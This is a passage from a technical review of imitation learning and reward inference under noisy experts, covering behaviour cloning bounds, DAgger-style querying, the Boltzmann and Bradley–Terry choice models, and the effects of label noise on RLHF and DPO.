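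Some of an expert's inconsistency follows a pattern over time, for example when it results from fatigue. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) feed the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers into the part of the system that decides whether to defer. They tested this on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

The invented example shows what such a system could gain. Suppose the expert who errs on 30% of hard cases is tired half the time, and errs on 10% when rested and 50% when tired. Deferring all 200 hard cases gives 100 errors in total. Deferring them only when the expert is rested gives 85, with half as many consultations. A real system would gain less, because it has to infer fatigue from a few recent answers, and in medicine it may take weeks to learn whether those answers were right.

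## What changes when the expert is imitated through a sequence of actions?

In most of the tasks so far, the student's answer to one case had no effect on the next. A hospital's next scan is the same whether or not the student read the last one correctly. Driving is different, because a driver who steers too far to the right is in a new situation a second later and needs a different action.

The simplest way to learn such a task from an expert is behaviour cloning. Someone records the expert doing the task many times, and every moment of the recording becomes a labelled case. The input is the state, such as the car's position and speed, and the label is the expert's action. The student uses these cases to learn a policy, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

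Imitating an expert is ordinary supervised learning until the model starts to act. Its training data come from states the expert visited. A good driver rarely drifts off the road, for example, so the data contain few or no examples of how to recover. One wrong action can take the model off the road, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the worst case. Suppose the student picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps and fails at every step from its first mistake onwards. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the student then loses the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is at most εH². If ε is 0.001, the student loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100, or 18.8 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the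 loss. If it could recover at once from every mistake, it would lose an average of only 0.1 steps out of 100, or 0.2 out of 200.

### Why a random expert can take longer to imitate

Theorists measure the student's performance by its regret, which is how much less total reward it earns on average than the expert. The student observes only the expert's actions, not the rewards.

Rajaraman and colleagues studied tasks with a limited number of states, |S|, in which the expert may follow a different rule at every step. If the expert is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state at the same step, the expected regret of behaviour cloning is at most proportional to |S|H²/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations. The regret comes from states missing from the demonstrations. In the worst case no method can do better, even one that can ask the expert for advice while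 acting.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the H² growth is avoidable when one rule covers all the steps. Their student picks from a list of candidate policies, Π, by minimising log loss. With a deterministic expert, its regret is at most proportional to R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H. But if every step needs its own rule, log|Π| also grows with H and the bound again grows with H², so the two results are consistent.

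With a random expert, the main term in Foster and colleagues' bound is proportional to

√(σ²·log|Π|/n)

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the total reward. With n demonstrations, the bound on regret now falls in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

The difference comes from how demonstrations rule out wrong policies. If the expert is deterministic, a single demonstration that differs from what a policy would do rules that policy out. After n demonstrations, any policy not yet ruled out probably differs from the expert in at most about log|Π|/n of all runs, and it can lose at most R in each of those runs.

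Suppose the expert comes to a fork and takes route A 55% of the time. No single demonstration rules out a policy that takes it 50% of the time. The share of demonstrations that use route A has a standard error of about five percentage points after 100 demonstrations and half a point after 10,000. If a student copies this share, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and its regret is that error multiplied by the difference in value between the routes. Random choices therefore slow learning only if they affect the outcome. If the routes are equally good, the error causes no regret, σ² is zero, and the bound again falls almost as fast as 1/n.

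Instead of copying how often the expert takes each route, a student can always take the more frequent one, as the chess models did at low temperature. But if the expert takes the better route only 51% of the time, the worse one will often appear more often in 100 demonstrations. Foster and colleagues proved that on some tasks, no method can avoid the slow rate. For any method, the regret on such a task is at least a constant times √(σ²/n) with a probability of at least one in eight.

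This appears to contradict Rajaraman and colleagues, who proved that a student can achieve an average rate of |S|H²·log(n)/n with a random expert. Their student copies the observed share of each action in states it has seen and acts at random elsewhere. Some datasets overstate the share of route A and others understate it, so the gains and losses cancel out when averaged over datasets. Foster and colleagues' lower bound applies to the single dataset a developer has. Foster and colleagues think the fast average rate occurs only in tasks with few states.

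When the expert is random, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow faster with the length of the task. In the worst case, σ² grows in proportion to H², so doubling the length takes four times as many demonstrations for the same regret, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. If no single action can change the outcome much, σ² grows only in proportion to H, and twice as many are enough.

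These results assume that the expert's policy is on the student's list, and they cover only behaviour cloning. In adversarial imitation, the student practises the task until a second model can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) finds that randomness in the environment can produce the slow rate in this setting, even with a deterministic expert.

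### Two good actions with a bad average

Steering angles vary continuously, so a student will almost never match the expert's action exactly. Maran, Metelli and Restelli point out in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) that a student with a tiny error in every state would count as wrong 100% of the time. Developers therefore often train the student to minimise the squared distance between its action and the expert's. The best single prediction under this loss is the average of the expert's actions in that state.

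Averaging works well if the expert aims for one good action and misses it slightly. Suppose a driver intends to turn 30 degrees to the right but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The average of 25 demonstrations will typically be within about a degree of the intended angle.

But suppose there is a tree ahead, and the driver steers 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. The average angle is zero, so a student that predicts the average drives into the tree. More demonstrations only bring its prediction closer to zero. If the driver goes right 60% of the time, the average is 6 degrees to the right, which may still hit the tree. A student that learned the whole distribution of angles could avoid the tree by choosing either peak.

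Researchers call such a set of actions multimodal. Robot developers often use generative policies, which produce actions much as image generators produce pictures, partly because these policies can represent several good actions at once. According to *MARS Policy* (2026), a robot needs this ability only at certain points in a task. Its method keeps several options open at those points and behaves deterministically elsewhere, which made training faster.

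The tree example may exaggerate how often averaging causes trouble in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) tested generative policies on common robotics benchmarks and found that they succeeded because they computed each action in several steps, with supervision of the intermediate steps and a suitable amount of randomness during training, not because they represented several good actions. A simple two-step regression model did about as well.

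An expert can be hard to imitate even when each state has only one good action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations don't solve the problem. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can solve it, which is one reason to disturb the expert on purpose.

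### When added noise helps

If a device nudges a car to the right while an expert is driving, the expert steers back to the left, and the recording then contains an example of how to recover. The label is correct because it records only the action the expert chose, not the nudge. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes a 2017 method that adds noise during demonstrations in this way, to cover states that the student might reach by mistake.

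If the expert's own hand slips to the right instead, the car ends up in the same place, but the recording wrongly labels steering right as the correct action on a straight road. The next few labels are still useful because they show the recovery.

Maran and colleagues proved that adding noise to the expert's actions before they take effect gives stronger guarantees about the student's performance. But these guarantees are relative to the expert's performance with the added noise, which may be worse than without it.

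*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) compared the two kinds of noise in simulation. In one task, a program controlled a robot arm to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg. They added random noise either to the robot's movement, leaving the recorded actions correct, or to the program's actions, which made the labels noisy. They matched the amounts so that both kinds of noise led the robot through a similar range of states. The table gives the success rates of students trained by behaviour cloning and tested with the highest of the three levels of movement noise.

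| Noise in the demonstrations | Movement noise, 200 demonstrations | Action noise, 200 demonstrations | Movement noise, 50 demonstrations | Action noise, 50 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27% | 34% | 17% | 18% |
| Medium | 57% | 58% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 82% | 73% | 70% | 49% |

At the high level, noisy labels did more damage when there were few demonstrations, a result Belkhale and colleagues stress. The student then had too few examples to average out the errors. At the low and medium levels, however, action noise was no worse than movement noise and sometimes better, probably because the recoveries helped the student more than the small label errors hurt it. Movement noise stopped helping beyond the levels in the table, probably because it spread the demonstrations too thinly.

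In a simpler task, a point had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With only 10 demonstrations and little noise during testing, students trained with action noise succeeded 78% to 89% of the time. When the researchers added movement noise as well, the success rate rose to between 95% and 100%.

Belkhale and colleagues also examined human demonstrations of the nut task. Students trained on 100 demonstrations from better, average and worse operators succeeded 36%, 12% and 2% of the time. The researchers expected less consistent demonstrations to produce worse students, and measured how much the operators' actions varied in similar states. The average operators' actions varied most, but the worse operators' actions varied no more than the better operators' did. The worse operators had picked up the nut in different ways, which this measure probably missed because it compares single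 moments rather than whole strategies. Their demonstrations were also almost twice as long as the better operators', so inconsistency was not the only difference.

Training with noise can also change how the expert behaves. In *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), the experts were programs that controlled simulated walking bodies and knew their exact positions and speeds, while the students saw only recent images. Students sometimes did better when they imitated an expert trained with extra noise in its motors than one trained for the exact conditions of the test, and they could predict the noise-trained expert's actions more accurately. Song and colleagues attribute this to the expert's actions changing less abruptly from one state to the next.

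Their theory also shows that random movement can leave a student with errors that no number of demonstrations can remove. The student can no longer work out the exact state from the images, so the same images can require different actions. Even a perfectly consistent expert can then look random, as with the radiologist whose errors depended on the scanner.

### Asking the expert during a task

Instead of disturbing the expert, a developer can let the student act and ask the expert what the student should have done. The best-known method, DAgger, has the expert label every state the student reaches, then retrains the student on all the labels collected so far. These labels show the student how to recover from its own mistakes.

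Foster and colleagues proved that such questions don't improve the worst-case regret without further assumptions, but they also constructed a task in which asking helps a lot. The expert's first action is random and very complicated to imitate, but any mistake is easy to repair at the second step. A student that can ask needs only a few runs to learn the repair, while one limited to demonstrations has to learn the complicated first step.

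Labelling every state takes a lot of the expert's time, so selective methods apply the idea of uncertainty sampling to the states a robot reaches. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that ThriftyDAgger brings in the expert when several versions of the student choose different actions, or when the robot seems unlikely to complete the task. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it struggles.

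When several actions are valid, disagreement between versions of the student is a poor guide to when it should ask the expert. If some versions have learned to pass the tree on the left and others on the right, they will keep disagreeing however often the expert answers. Versions that average the demonstrations will eventually agree, but on driving into the tree, and the student will ask many needless questions before they do. Reducing the standard error of the average to one degree takes 25 demonstrations from the driver who always turns right with small errors, but 900 from the driver who goes either way.

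Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by asking about unfamiliar states, whether or not the student is unsure what to do in them. Their method, CRSAIL, works as follows:

1. The student learns from some initial demonstrations and then acts on its own for a few runs.
2. For every state it visits, the method measures the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labelled.
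3. The developer chooses a fraction α, such as 0.93, and the method sets a threshold that 93% of these distances exceed.
4. After each later run, the expert labels only the states whose distance is above the threshold, and the student retrains.

The student queries the expert about most states at first. Because the threshold stays fixed, it queries less often as labelled states fill the regions it visits. The rule for setting the threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that normally guarantees how often new cases will exceed a threshold. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold here, because the student keeps changing and successive states are related.

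The method was tested on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and making a one-legged robot hop. The table shows the number of questions as a percentage of DAgger's.

| Task | Best earlier selective method | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing | 54.2% | 28.3% |
| Hopping | 27.6% | 36.7% |

On the pendulum, CRSAIL made over 96% fewer queries to the expert than DAgger and 65% fewer than the best earlier method. On the pushing task, it made about 27% fewer queries than its closest competitor before the student reached the expert's level and 48% fewer over the whole training run, so much of the reduction came after the student had learned the task.

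On the hopping task, it queried the expert a third more often than ThriftyDAgger did, but the policies it trained reached the expert's level in 24 of 25 runs, compared with 22 for ThriftyDAgger. The hopping expert usually fell after a few hops, so many states in the demonstrations led to a fall, and a state's familiarity did not mean it was safe.

The experts in these tests were trained neural networks, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people who make random mistakes. The method stops requesting labels for a state once the expert has labelled at least five others close enough to it. If an expert choosing between two actions is right 60% of the time, a majority of five labels is right only 68% of the time, and the student would benefit from more labels in states where the method has stopped requesting them.

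## What can be learned about goals and preferences from noisy choices?

A student that imitates a driver learns what the driver does. It could instead try to work out what the driver wants, such as a fast trip or a safe one, and then find its own way to get it. If it succeeds, it can avoid the driver's mistakes and handle situations the driver never faced. Researchers represent what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Reward inference is the task of estimating this function from the person's behaviour.

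The student needs a model of how people's choices depend on their goals. It can't assume that people always choose the best option, because then a single slip would rule out the person's true goals.

### The Boltzmann model

The most common model makes better options more likely without making them certain. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

exp(β × reward)

β measures how consistently a person chooses. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they pick the best option almost every time. β works like the inverse of a language model's temperature.

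For two options, A and B, the model becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are their rewards. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Solving for the rewards gives β(r_A − r_B) = ln(P/(1 − P)). If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, the right-hand side is ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99, so when β is 1 the reward gap is about 1.

In this model, people make random errors. They choose the worse option more often when the two options are close in value, but never more than half the time.

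### How noise reveals the strength of a preference

A perfectly consistent person always chooses A, whether it is slightly better or far better, so their choices show only that A is better. With β = 1, a noisy person chooses A 73% of the time if it is better by 1, 88% if it is better by 2 and 95% if it is better by 3, so we can estimate how much better A is from how often they choose it.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that this difference can be as large as possible. The proof uses choices between two actions where the same action is best under every reward function the student considers. A perfectly rational person always takes that action, so the student learns nothing, but a Boltzmann chooser's probabilities identify the reward function exactly.

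The proof assumes that the student knows those probabilities, but a real student has to estimate them from a limited number of choices, and noise is most informative about options that are fairly close. If the gap is 1, the estimate from 100 choices has a standard error of about 0.2. If the gap is 5, the person has a 51% chance of choosing A all 100 times, which would tell the student only that the gap is large.

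Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, because only their product affects the probabilities. If someone chooses A 73% of the time, the reward for A may be higher by 1 with a β of 1, or higher by 10 with a β of 0.1. In the second case, the person cares much more about the choice but makes it less carefully.

If the log-odds of a choice equal β, the person's consistency, times the reward gap between the options, then choices alone can't separate β from the gap. This doesn't matter for predicting the same person's choices in the same conditions, but it matters when a student model combines choices from different people. Suppose Ann chooses A over B 73% of the time and Ben chooses B over A 88% of the time. If both have a β of 1, Ann's reward gap is about 1 and Ben's is about 2, so B has the higher total reward. If Ann's β is 0.25 and Ben's is still 1, Ann's gap is about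 4 and A has the higher total.

### When people are biased as well as noisy

Suppose a man would enjoy a distant café more than a nearby one, but he thinks only about the next few minutes and always walks to the nearby one. A student model starts with even odds on which café he prefers. It assumes that his choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and that the reward gap is 1 either way. Each walk multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong café by 2.7. After ten walks, those odds are 22,000 to 1, so the student would have done better to ignore the data.

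Chan and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, which they used because a real person's true reward function can't be looked up. They gave each simulated person one flaw in planning, such as short-sightedness, optimism or an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. An algorithm then inferred the person's reward function from their behaviour. When it treated a biased person as merely noisy, with a β of 10, its conclusions could be worse than its starting assumptions.

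A student that knew a person's exact bias could learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In small random worlds, this was true of every flaw tested except one based on loss aversion, provided the flaw had the right strength. In a driving simulation, the student had to tell four reward functions apart. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the student gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 nats of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. The student gained 0.70 nats from this driver, about enough to narrow four possibilities down to two.

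These results weaken the claim that the pattern of errors matters less than whether they are random. A student trained only to match its teacher can copy a short-sighted driver without any account of why the driver acts that way. But inferring the driver's goals requires knowing the pattern, because the same action points to different goals under different biases. The actions may not reveal which bias is present. For example, ten walks to the nearby café are equally consistent with short-sightedness and with a preference for that café.

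The student may not need a perfect model of the bias. In many of the simulations, a student given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed mere noise. But real people have several biases at once, and a student would first have to identify them.

### Estimating a person's consistency

A simpler remedy keeps the Boltzmann model but estimates β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) told people what to aim for and found the β that best explained their choices. This also deals with the problem of scale, because the researchers knew the rewards. They then used that β to infer unknown rewards on a grid of coloured squares.

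With very noisy simulated people, the fitted β worked much better than the usual default of 1 and about as well as the true value. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is better than B by 1 under the person's true goals, but the person picks B by mistake. The probability of this mistake is 27% if β is 1 but only 0.7% if β is 5. A student that assumes too high a β therefore treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true goals. Assuming too low a β mainly makes the student more cautious.

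Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or judged an experience by its most intense moment, but not when they were optimistic. With a lower β, the student gives less weight to misleading choices but still misinterprets them. In the café example, a β of 0.1 would still leave the odds after ten walks in favour of the wrong café, but by 2.7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Some of the harm that Chan and colleagues measured may have occurred because the β they assumed, 10, was too high.

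The best kind of evidence to ask for also depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons between two options when people were consistent, but less informative when people were noisy. A noisy demonstrator can take actions that reveal little, whereas the student can choose which two options to compare so that the ranking is informative. In a test with seven real users, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to control, but made little difference to comparisons, where the users made few mistakes.

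### How consistent are the people who train chatbots?

Developers use the Bradley–Terry model to train chatbots on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people choose, usually with β fixed at 1 for everyone. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

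Agreement between labellers varies with the task. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), and nearly 80% of the time on which of two chatbot answers was better in *TaP* (2025). For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, researchers and labellers agreed 63% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 new participants matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

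Much of the disagreement concerns answers of similar quality. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained labellers with members of the public on 209 pairs and allowed ties. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a decisive choice. Labellers who can't declare a tie have to pick an answer, and their picks may look like errors.

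Most preference datasets contain no repeats, so they can't show how often labellers agree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of pairs overall, 74% of those where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. If every change was a reversal and the pairs within each group were equally close, the reward gaps under the Bradley–Terry model are about 1.7 and 0.9. The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same".

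The researchers also trained a reward model that used what the chatbot remembered about each user. It predicted 73% of strong preferences, compared with 59% for standard reward models. This is almost the same as the participants' self-consistency on strong preferences, but under the same assumptions, a perfect model could reach about 85%.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't express a preference at all. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version at 0. When the same person rated prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons.

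If people choose at random between two greetings, a reward model will correctly learn that neither is better, and only the labels are wasted. Ratings that depend on wording are a bigger problem, because a model can learn to respond to the wording.

Software that flags suspicious labels gives very different estimates of the noise in public datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports shares from 1.4% to 47.8%, with 39% for HH-RLHF. The highest figure is hard to take literally because, by the formula for extra data, learning with random flips at that rate would require about 500 times as many labels. The software also can't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference.

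### What flipped labels do to a chatbot

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped some of them, and trained a smaller language model on the resulting labels with DPO. They measured the win rate (how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before this training). Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong.

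The study also compared three kinds of noise: label flips that were equally likely on every pair, Boltzmann errors concentrated on close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind each verdict. At the same overall error rate, all three did similar harm. This supports the claim that the pattern of errors matters little, but only for random errors, because none of the three included a bias that labellers shared.

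Reversed labels can weaken a reward model without an obvious loss of accuracy. Wu reversed random labels in HH-RLHF and measured the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. This difference halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. Yet reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a similar effect. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, the gap between their scores is 2. After 20% of the labels are reversed, A is preferred 73% of the time and the gap falls to 1, but A still ranks first.

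To test the effect on a chatbot's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. As the share of reversed labels rose, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the chosen answers lower. At 50%, they were no better than random picks. The damaged models' own scores for the chosen answers still rose when there were more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have noticed the problem. This happened because the top score in a larger set tends to be higher.

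### Training objectives that allow for noise

If random flips are the problem, a developer can build them into the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, proposed

loss = −ln[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η)

Here Δ is the model's estimated reward gap in favour of the labelled answer, and η is the assumed noise rate. Apart from a constant, this loss is the earlier correction that adds noise to a model's prediction. Unlike ordinary log loss, it has an upper limit (1.39 at η = 0.2), so the model can fit a few labels poorly without a very large loss.

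The table gives win rates in percent for a 3-billion-parameter model, as judged by GPT-5. In the reward-model rows, the untuned chatbot wrote 20 answers and the reward model picked one. The flips were added to whatever noise the datasets already contained.

| Training and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Corrected DPO, dialogue | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
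| DPO, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Corrected DPO, summaries | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
| Reward model, dialogue | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Corrected reward model, dialogue | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 |
| Reward model, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Corrected reward model, summaries | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

The correction clearly helped DPO, but helped the reward models less. Some of the benefit may have little to do with wrong labels. A variant of DPO with different regularisation and no noise correction scored 86.5 on summaries when no extra labels were flipped, slightly more than corrected DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, another noise-robust method scored 82.9 on summaries, also better than corrected DPO. However, Gao and colleagues found that stronger regularisation didn't help ordinary DPO, although discarding low-confidence labels did help with some kinds of noise.

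Wang and colleagues used one noise rate for all pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the probability of a flip depend on the pair, and estimates it from features of the comparison. This is more realistic, but it still treats a minority choice as a flipped preference.

### Differences of taste and shared biases

Most disagreement between labellers doesn't come from mistakes, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Labellers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. In a sample of these pairs, answer length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. Other causes included formatting, unclear prompts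 and whether the chatbot should have refused.

A noise correction can turn such differences into false certainty. Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A because they like its style, and nobody makes a mistake. Ordinary training gives a reward gap of 1 between the two answers. With an assumed noise rate of 20%, Wang and colleagues' loss gives a gap of 2. At 27% or more, the loss treats the whole minority as mistaken, and the gap grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that setting the rate too high is safe, but they assume that one answer in each pair is better for everyone.

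Even if a reward model correctly estimates the gap in reward between two answers, a chatbot trained on it can ignore what a minority of users want. If 60% of users want long answers and 40% want short ones, a chatbot that always maximises the average reward will always write long answers. Averaging improves the chatbot when the inconsistency comes from a single labeller's lapses, but it gives many users the wrong answer when the inconsistency comes from lasting differences between them.

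In practice, reward models often don't even learn the right gap. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed, even after training on every individual label. Their alternative predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. It distinguished the two kinds of pair better, improving the AUC by 0.16.

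Shared biases are harder to detect because they produce agreement. If most labellers choose longer answers because length looks like effort, a reward model will learn to score longer answers higher. As with the man and the nearby café, the choices don't show whether the labellers have a bias or a real preference for length, and a chatbot trained on the scores will write longer answers either way.

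Wu's experiments show that the harm from systematic errors can depend heavily on which pairs are mislabeled. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the reward models' signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. Both changes were systematic, so randomness can't explain the contrast. Wu suggests that reward models learn most from close pairs. Gao and colleagues' Boltzmann errors also fell mainly on close pairs but did no special harm, probably because most labels on those pairs were still correct.

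Some systematic errors do little damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on the original labels scored 84% on a standard benchmark. Training on systematically shifted labels gave scores between 81% and 85%, while training with half the labels replaced by random ones gave 76%. A shift may do little harm because it can leave most of the ranking intact.

Inconsistency and bias can also occur together. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. So the annotators' errors may not cancel out the way random flips would. But the scale could explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

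*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes monitoring labellers by showing them some pairs of answers twice and paying them partly for consistency. According to its analysis, this can reveal more about a labeller's diligence than comparing their choices with an expert's, especially when people are evenly divided. The check would catch a labeller who clicks at random, but not one who always picks the longer answer, because that labeller's choices would be perfectly consistent.
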